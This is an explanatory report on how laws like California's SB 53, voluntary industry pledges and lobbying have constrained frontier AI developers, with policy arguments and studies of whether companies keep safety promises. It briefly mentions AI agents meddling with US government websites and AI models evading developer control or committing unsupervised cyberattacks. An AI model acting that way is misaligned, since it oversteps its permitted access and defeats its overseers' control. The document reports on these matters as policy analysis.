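# How well regulation, industry agreements and informal pressure have constrained AI developers

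## Three ways to constrain an AI developer, and how to tell whether one has worked

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. SB 53, the AI safety law California passed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue also passed $500 million in the previous year. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that no human is supervising,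 and a model that evades its developer's control.

Companies still mostly decide for themselves what to do about these risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The report also notes that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

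### The three routes

People who want to limit what frontier developers do have tried draft rules, voluntary agreements and informal influence.

A draft rule is a proposed bill, regulation or code of practice that is not yet in force. An example is Utah's HB 286, a bill from early 2026 written by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia wanted the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and he wanted whistleblowers to have a right to sue.

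A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. An industry agreement is a set of safety promises that competing developers make jointly. In September 2026, for instance, executives of six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal safety controls and an outside auditor to check them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

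Informal influence is pressure on a decision-maker outside formal procedure, such as lobbying, campaign money, private letters, staff revolts or threats to withhold cooperation. The people under pressure sit in oversight bodies, meaning any body with power to check a developer, such as a regulator, a legislature, an attorney general, a state testing institute or the company's own board. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, faced this kind of pressure too. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia had withdrawn it and plans to bring it back.

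In Utah the pressure was against a limit on developers, but pressure can also support one, as when employees urge a board to delay a release. The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, but the sequence of events doesn't establish that the bill would have passed without it.

### What counts as a constraint

That doubt applies to almost every claim that some measure restrained an AI company, so "constraint" here has a strict meaning: a change that a developer would not have made without the measure and that puts it at some disadvantage. The disadvantage might be lost money, a delayed release, an abandoned product or an embarrassing disclosure. The definition includes a disadvantage because a company might make a change without one for almost any reason, including good publicity.

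Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied the safety promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. They could check whether a company's public documents matched its promises, but not whether the company had changed anything because of them. They recommended that future commitments require companies to report whether they have changed anything as a result.

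Scholars of international law had the same argument three decades ago. Researchers had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little enforcement, and some concluded that enforcement was not very important. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but argued that it didn't support this conclusion, because the compliance figures suffer from selection. States help write the treaties they join, and a government that signs only what it already meant to do will comply perfectly without changing its behavior. The worry seems stronger for a safety framework, since the company writes the terms alone.

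Some scholars reacted by giving up on measuring compliance. Putnam (2019) calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour, which seems right. Compliance is worth recording as long as it isn't treated as the only measure of whether a constraint has worked.

It helps to keep four claims about a measure apart, because each needs its own evidence:

- Adoption: a legislature passed the measure, or a company signed it. A vote or a signature proves this. Most drafts never get so far. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, a tally that appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
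- Compliance: the developer does what the measure requires. It may manage this by standing still.
- Effect: the developer behaves differently from how it would have behaved without the measure. Effect and compliance can come apart in both directions. A company that narrowly misses a hard target may have changed more than one that meets an easy target.
- Durability: the change survives once it becomes expensive or unpopular. Sometimes the measure itself doesn't survive. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law built around notices, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

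### A law that requires what a company already does

Suppose a large developer put a safety framework on its website in 2024. On 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 takes effect, and the company must now publish such a framework and follow it. The example is realistic, since California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though their reporting was uneven.

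On 1 January the framework is on the company's website, as it would have been if the bill had failed. The company complies fully with the measure the state adopted, but the measure has had no effect.

Eighteen months later, a rival has released a stronger model, and the company's managers would like to drop the framework because its tests add weeks to every release. Without the law, they would take the page down and put up with some awkward questions from reporters. The law lets the attorney general sue for up to $1 million per violation, both for failing to publish a framework and for failing to follow it. If the managers keep the page up and keep running the tests for that reason, the law now constrains the company. An observer who compared the company on the two dates would see no difference, because what changed is what the company would have done without the law.

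Anthropic (2025) made this argument about its own industry when it endorsed the bill, warning that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Shortly before the law took effect, the company added that the law would ensure developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

SB 53 does much more to ensure that a developer has a framework than to control what the framework contains. A developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This duty covers only the document that the developer uses to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it issued a new version of the voluntary policy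 that no longer committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in operation. The new version did weaken the promise of stronger safeguards later. Anthropic's published version history lists three more revisions by the end of May.

So a duty to publish lets outsiders see when a developer lowers its standards, but doesn't forbid it. A developer that starts well above the legal minimum can lower its standards considerably and still comply. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Publicity probably constrains developers more than the penalty does.

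Unlike the example, the real statute also imposes duties beyond publication, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers. It therefore probably had a small effect on its first day, rather than none.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues broke the 2023 promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero meant that the search had found no adequate document, so the company might have done nothing, or it might have done the work without publishing it. Companies can have good reason not to publish some details, such as how they guard their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A positive score may overstate what a company did, because it rests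 on the company's own account. Williams and Freund similarly object that, in the risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Legal reporting duties are of limited help in judging whether a constraint has worked. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The public instead gets an anonymised annual summary, which the state does not have to start producing until January 2027.

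Several measures also act at once. Anthropic (2026) credits its scaling policy with pushing it to build the safeguards it switched on in May 2025, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That may well be true, because the policy contained if-then commitments (promises to take a stated precaution once a model reaches a stated level of capability), and the filters are what such a promise should produce. But Anthropic had signed the White House commitments two months before it published the policy, and SB 53 was already before the California legislature by May 2025. The company may also have wanted the filters anyway, and nobody outside it can tell how much each of these factors contributed.

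Companies also influence lawmakers. Anthropic says it hoped from the start that policies like its own would inform legislation, and it counts California's law among the results. A close match between a statute and industry practice can therefore mean either that the law changed what companies do or that lawmakers copied what companies were already doing.

Companies also act on rules they expect, which makes a rule's effect harder to identify. Anthropic released its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's AI safety law took effect, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The link is easy to see in that case because the law had already passed. But if a company writes a safety policy while legislators are still debating a bill, and keeps the policy after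 the bill fails, nothing in the record will connect the two. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, as KQED recalled when Anthropic backed the second. Anything developers did because they expected SB 1047 to pass now looks voluntary.

In the worked example too, if the imaginary company published its 2024 framework because its lawyers expected legislation, then the prospect of a law had an effect two years early, and the zero on 1 January is too low.

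Drafts also change while companies prepare for them, so a developer that adjusts to a draft has to guess what the final version will require. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on AI developers in three areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December one of the bill's two sponsors was reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive.

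A constraint that works by deterrence may therefore produce no visible change in behavior. If every large developer still has a safety framework in 2028, either SB 53 kept the frameworks in place or no company wanted to drop one. Better evidence would come from a company that visibly wanted to do something but held back, or from developers just below the $500 million threshold dropping their frameworks while those above it kept theirs. Such evidence is rare, so much of what follows relies on weaker signs, mainly the order of events and what a company gave up by making a change.

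### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | KQED |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Broadband Breakfast |
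| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic |
| 12 February 2026 | White House office writes to Utah's Senate majority leader against HB 286 | Broadband Breakfast |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Williams and Freund |
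| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| 29 September 2026 | Six AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Crowell & Moring |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 1 December 2026 | Fiefia defends state AI laws at a Washington panel on federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law | Keith |

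## Four views on what restrains AI companies

Because the evidence is so hard to interpret, people who argue about AI policy rely heavily on general beliefs about what influences companies. Some trust companies to police themselves, while others trust only laws that carry penalties. A third group would start with disclosure and add stronger powers later. A fourth, more pessimistic group expects companies to end up shaping any constraint that others try to impose on them.

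People move between these positions or hold two at once. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has argued for both penalties and disclosure. Vice President JD Vance belongs to an administration that favors self-policing, yet he distrusts the companies that ask for regulation. Most of the disagreement is about one or two weak premises in each argument.

### Companies should police themselves

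In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg replied on X that each lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it safely can, according to the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026).

Two weeks later President Trump and six AI executives signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms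 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Neither man set out the whole argument. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer knows its own models better than any outsider does, and can change or withdraw them faster.
2. A developer that ships an unsafe model pays for it, because users leave and injured people sue.
3. These costs are large enough to make a developer slow down when safety requires it, even if its rivals don't.
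4. So limits from outside would add delay and very little safety.

Few people dispute the claim about knowledge and speed. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model". Both companies acted without waiting for a regulator. But outsiders have only the companies' own accounts of their motives, and the companies may have had other reasons for the delays.

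The claim about costs is much weaker. Zuckerberg mainly argues that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", which gives labs a "strong natural incentive" to fix them (Kitson 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He also expects trust and alignment to become the main differences between models (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). This seems right about a model that disobeys its user, but a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction is doing what its user asks. The user is satisfied, and the people who get hurt aren't customers, so they can't put pressure on the lab by cancelling a subscription.

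Zuckerberg's other incentive, legal liability, does cover harm to strangers, but a court can't collect more than the company is worth. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $200 million and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident doing $500 billion of damage. The delay would prevent $500 million of expected damage, so it is well worth it for society. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $100 million, less than the cost of the delay. If it considers only its own money, it will release the model without delay.

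The numbers are invented, but the gap they illustrate exists whenever the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar complaint about the accord, telling reporters that the American people bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions. He wants robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies.

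Self-policing also depends on law more than the phrase suggests. Trump said that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). So his administration's disagreement with its critics is partly about whether the law should intervene before or after harm occurs. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had meddled with US government websites, the White House said that notifying the government was "not optional", according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

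Sarah Myers West, who advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI and now co-directs the nonprofit AI Now, thinks self-regulation achieves even less. In the same article she says that it "has consistently done one thing, which is failed to work", and that it hasn't ensured that companies comply with existing laws.

It would be easier to judge who is right if the government made its own checks public. The administration has a framework for reviewing frontier models, and in September a coalition of groups asked it to release the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) presents the release as a matter of democratic accountability, since the public has to be able to oversee the government's reviews.

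Some people who hold this view may see self-policing as a stage that could lead to legislation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. But the accord's signers, including Trump, wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" as the technology develops.

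### Only binding law with penalties works

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have applied to AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause critical harm, and put guardrails in place. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the large labs' safety commitments admirable, but said such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, had backed the bill because he wanted "legislation with real teeth".

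Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, gives the fullest version of the argument. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers, and defended it in an opinion piece. Combined with Wiener's point about enforcement, his case is:

1. Safety work takes time, and a company that skips it reaches the market first.
2. Its competitors then "face pressure to do the same", even though no company wants its models to cause harm.
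3. A company can drop a promise when that pressure grows, because nobody can enforce it.
4. A legal penalty removes the gain from cutting corners, and does so for every company at once.
5. So when safety becomes expensive, only a law will hold.

This argument doesn't assume that companies act in bad faith. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores says that a race to market punishes companies "for being reasonable". Wiener makes the same point in an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. He says he wouldn't trust the industry with voluntary commitments, but "that's not casting aspersions on anyone. This is capitalism." The argument is harder to answer than an accusation of greed because a company's managers can make a promise sincerely and still find two years later that keeping it means losing to a competitor that made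 none.

Supporters of these bills often add that the bills require very little. Bores told reporters that his bill largely copied promises that companies had made to the Biden administration and, in 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The think tank AEI quotes him as writing that the act "will not require many changes" from most AI companies and would mainly ensure that none had an economic incentive to cut corners. He expects the promises to weaken and wants a law in place before they do.

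He and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, also answered critics who called the act unworkable. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), they noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI, and took this as proof that the largest developers could follow such rules. This is fairly good evidence that the duties are feasible, but weaker evidence that New York needed to make them compulsory, since the companies had chosen to sign.

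Aguirre (2024) makes a cruder and less convincing argument from the same side in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He says that the bill simply held companies to promises they had already made, and that the only reasonable interpretation of their "furious lobbying" against it is that they want to be accountable to no one.

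Another interpretation is that a company may intend to keep a promise but not want a prosecutor to decide what the promise meant. Anthropic supports regulation, but its co-founder Jack Clark complained that some of the RAISE Act's key definitions were "overly broad/unclear", according to the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

The weakest premise is the one about penalties. A fine makes cutting corners unprofitable only if the fine, multiplied by the chance that the state catches the company and wins, is larger than the gain. Under the RAISE Act as signed, the fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, even a fine it was certain to receive would cost only about two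 days of revenue, and the leading developers are much bigger. A company that could release a model three weeks earlier by skipping a test would probably accept the fine.

The bill originally proposed fines of 5 percent of the company's spending on computing for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, which AEI estimated at $5 million to $15 million. That is a better design because the penalty grows with the model, but even the $15 million fine would equal only about eleven days of revenue for the same company.

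Defenders of these laws can answer that companies have more to fear from a statute than fines. A company officially found to have broken a safety law might also lose customers, staff and support in the legislature. That may be enough to restrain companies, but then the main deterrent is publicity, as it probably is under SB 53.

### Start with disclosure and evaluation, and add powers later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a different approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended the principle "trust, but verify" without endorsing any particular bill.

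Three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines, a change he explained in Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The advocacy group Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, welcomed the new version and its "trust-but-verify" approach. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The reasoning seems to be:

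1. Nobody knows yet which safety methods work best, so a law that prescribed methods would probably prescribe some bad ones.
2. A law can instead let each company choose its methods and then hold it to what it publishes. Legislatures can pass such a law, because it asks for little that the companies don't already do.
3. Published plans, incident reports and independent evaluators (outside organizations that test a developer's models or audit its safety controls) will show where the companies' own controls fail.
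4. Legislators will use that knowledge to add powers in time.

California and New York have both followed the second step closely. Under both laws, companies choose their own methods and standards and must then keep the commitments they make (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters because a model can do damage before any customer sees it, for example by escaping its developer's control. The approach also passed, a year after the more demanding bill had failed.

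Some evidence also supports the claim that outsiders learn from disclosure. When the working group warned that the danger from AI-assisted weapons had grown, it cited the developers, whose "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The companies published that information voluntarily, and a company might stop once it saw that candid reports led to stricter laws. That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory early.

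Almost everyone supports using evaluators, including Zuckerberg, who calls it "industry best practice" and wants more of them. People disagree about who should choose and pay them and what they should measure. Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative whose bill the White House opposed, told a December panel that his colleagues were trying to work out how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, objected that nobody had yet defined what an AI audit would measure, Keith reports.

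Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI and law, writes that if anyone can self-certify as an evaluator, evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A strict evaluator would lose its clients to a lenient one. Evaluators would then face the same pressure that Bores sees among developers, unless a public body licenses evaluators and can revoke their licenses.

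Still, the premise most likely to fail is the last one, that someone will be able and willing to add powers later. New York offers some reason for optimism. Its law came after California's and went further. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that is funded by fees on developers and can issue rules without further legislation.

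But a weak first step can also block later ones. Federal proposals with this structure usually offer a single national standard in return for overriding state laws. If the federal agency can't raise the standard itself, Congress has to pass another law to do so. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) makes this objection to a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026. He quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, as saying that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

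Fiefia worries about even a temporary override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the three-year provision in one federal bill. On the same panel, neither he nor Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If they're right, the extra powers could easily come only after the accident they were supposed to prevent.

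This objection doesn't rule out disclosure laws, but it suggests checking whether an agency can tighten a law's rules without new legislation, and whether the law stops anyone else from acting in the meantime. New York's law does well on the first point, and as a state law it can't stop other states from going further.

### Companies shape the rules, whatever form they take

Regulatory capture happens when an oversight body comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. People who worry about it fall into two camps that distrust each other. One expects industry to weaken the rules, while the other expects large companies to welcome rules and use them against small competitors.

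Teri Olle spoke for the first camp after the SB 1047 veto. She directs Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, and said that its failure showed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Her worry rests on a familiar argument:

1. A safety rule costs a few companies a great deal, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else.
2. So those companies spend more on the outcome than anyone on the other side.
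3. Officials, legislators and auditors need things that the companies have, such as campaign money, technical knowledge and fees.
4. So the rules come out weaker than the public would choose, whether they take the form of a law, a pact or an audit.

Leading the Future, a political action committee with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, paid for attack ads against Bores, partly because of the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Voluntary measures give companies even more influence, because they can help write the terms. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) reports, citing a single unnamed source, that the idea for the White House accord came out of a conversation with Zuckerberg, who had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

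Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, told the Associated Press that AI companies can put undue pressure on both their internal safety teams and the evaluators they hire.

Showing that the effort changed the outcome is much harder. New York's bill at one stage carried fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the AI Alliance, an industry coalition that promotes open-source AI and opposed the bill. The signed law caps them at $3 million. The sponsors say they passed it over "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists".

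People who fear capture will point to the nine-tenths cut in the penalty, while others will note that New York passed the law anyway. Both are right, but neither fact shows who cut the fine or why. Legislators also change bills because critics persuade them, and Clark's complaint about vague definitions might have been correct. Evidence of capture would have to show that a change served the companies and that legislators wouldn't have made it on the merits.

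The second camp has friends in the White House. In September 2026 Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he named no company and didn't say what he thought they would gain. He didn't reject regulation either: he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules, so that the rules would stick. The usual explanation of what a large company stands to gain is this:

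1. Complying with a safety law has a fixed cost, such as lawyers, tests and paperwork.
2. A fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one.
3. Large companies know this, and support regulation because of it.
4. So their support is a reason to suspect the rules.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million compliance program takes 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and half the revenue of a company earning $10 million. Schruers makes the same argument about conflicting state laws, which he thinks could lead some smaller services to pull out of a state.

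The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, though, because of their thresholds. The $10 million company is far too small for SB 53's heavier duties. The AI Alliance makes a stronger case that the RAISE Act could hurt small companies it doesn't cover. It argues that the Act would discourage the developers of the most capable open models, and that startups and researchers who build on those models would lose access to them.

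The claim about motives is weaker still. If strict rules protected the largest companies, those companies and their executives should be spending money to get more such rules passed. But Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is funding an effort to defeat a sponsor of the RAISE Act. A company might still fight a demanding state law while lobbying for a mild federal one to replace it, but that would fit Olle's worry better than Vance's. Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for a law applies at least as well to the voluntary accord his own administration signed, since one of the companies suggested it.

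Both fears can come true at once, because a law could require a great deal of paperwork but do little for safety, which would burden newcomers without restraining the leaders. Whether a bill would do this can be judged from what it requires, which companies it covers, and whether it makes the release of a dangerous model less likely, but not from its purpose clause.

### The questions that divide them

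Much of this quarrel is about facts, and six questions matter most.

1. Do companies keep their safety promises once keeping them becomes expensive? Bores says flatly that they have failed to, and West agrees. Zuckerberg's argument depends on their being wrong.

2. Do agreements between rivals hold? An agreement could solve the problem Bores describes without a law, since nobody loses ground if everyone slows down together. It would have to survive the moment when one company could gain by leaving. Zuckerberg thinks companies don't need such agreements at all.

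3. How much of a strict draft survives until it becomes law? People who want penalties are usually defending the bill they would like to pass. If legislatures reliably remove the penalties, the realistic alternative to self-policing is a disclosure law.

4. Do laws in force change what developers do? If they do so despite such small fines, then publicity or the fear of something worse must be doing the work, and that would favor starting with disclosure.

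5. Who influences the overseers, and in which direction? Olle's fear predicts that industry pressure mostly loosens the rules. Vance's predicts that the biggest companies push for rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Employees and safety groups lobby too, so the pressure needn't all come from one side.

6. Does AI change too fast for any of this? David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". He takes that as a reason for concern about leaving safety to the companies, and calls the accord "no substitute for hard law". But no legislature writes a law in weeks, so someone who trusts the companies could cite the same fact as a reason to leave the decisions with them.

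## Do companies keep their own safety promises?

Outsiders have caught AI companies in only a few plain breaches of their safety promises. This is weaker evidence for Zuckerberg's case for self-policing than it seems, because companies have easier ways to avoid a promise than breaking it. They often word promises so loosely that nothing would count as a breach, and they often rewrite them before they become hard to keep.

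### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. The White House set up no mechanism to check whether the companies kept these promises.

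When Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories, the average company met 53 percent of their 30 indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, or 83 percent. Apple did worst, with 4, or 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the study's cut-off at the end of 2024. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 got nothing. (One line of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores in it work out to 17.)

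Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on any of the others may have kept its promise without disclosing that it had. This is quite plausible for weight security.

Low scores on the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws are better evidence of real failures. A company that offers such a bounty has good reason to advertise it, because a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The average score was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. At least some of those eight probably had no bounty that covered their AI systems.

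Some of the high scores also overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated media, but eight of the 16 made no audio or image models and so passed without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84 percent. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

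Some promises were too vague to score with much confidence. For example, it is unclear what a company would have to do to "advance privacy". Two people scored each company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the selection effect that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described in treaties.

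### What the Seoul signatories published

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework. This promise is easier to check, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. Twelve companies kept it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of them may have published one since.

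A third of the eighteen signatories in that study therefore failed to produce a framework, although they could largely choose its contents. The companies with the most capable models did better than the rest. Counting broken promises is a poor way to rank companies, because it favors those that made none. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework.

The core of a safety framework is the if-then commitment. A complete commitment specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will block requests for that help and guard the model's weights more closely, and will pause if it can't do this in time. This form suits people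 who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because the company has to take the precautions only if the capability arrives.

A company can be vague in several parts of a safety commitment. It can leave "severe risk" undefined, choose the tests later, promise to "develop" safeguards without saying which, or say only that management "may consider" a pause. Because the commitment depends on all of its parts, one vague part is often enough to make it impossible to break.

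Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, looked for these parts in the twelve frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may". The median framework scored 18 percent overall. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8.

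The median score of 18 percent means that companies have promised rather little compared with a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. The scores don't measure whether companies keep the promises they have made.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have promised. G42, an Emirati company, commits to yearly outside audits. OpenAI has a standing group that advises its leadership on safety, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. An imaginary company that copied the best-scoring practice on each of the 65 criteria would score 54 percent, three times the median. Since at least one company has already promised each of these practices, technical difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

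But safety promises are easier to make for a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. G42's framework, which SaferAI had helped write, came third overall.

The frameworks are weakest on the commitments that outsiders would most want to hold companies to. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. All scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Most kept discretion over whether to pause.

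The study did find one clear breach. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, had no such thresholds. Removing them did not break a settled promise, because the first version was only a draft.

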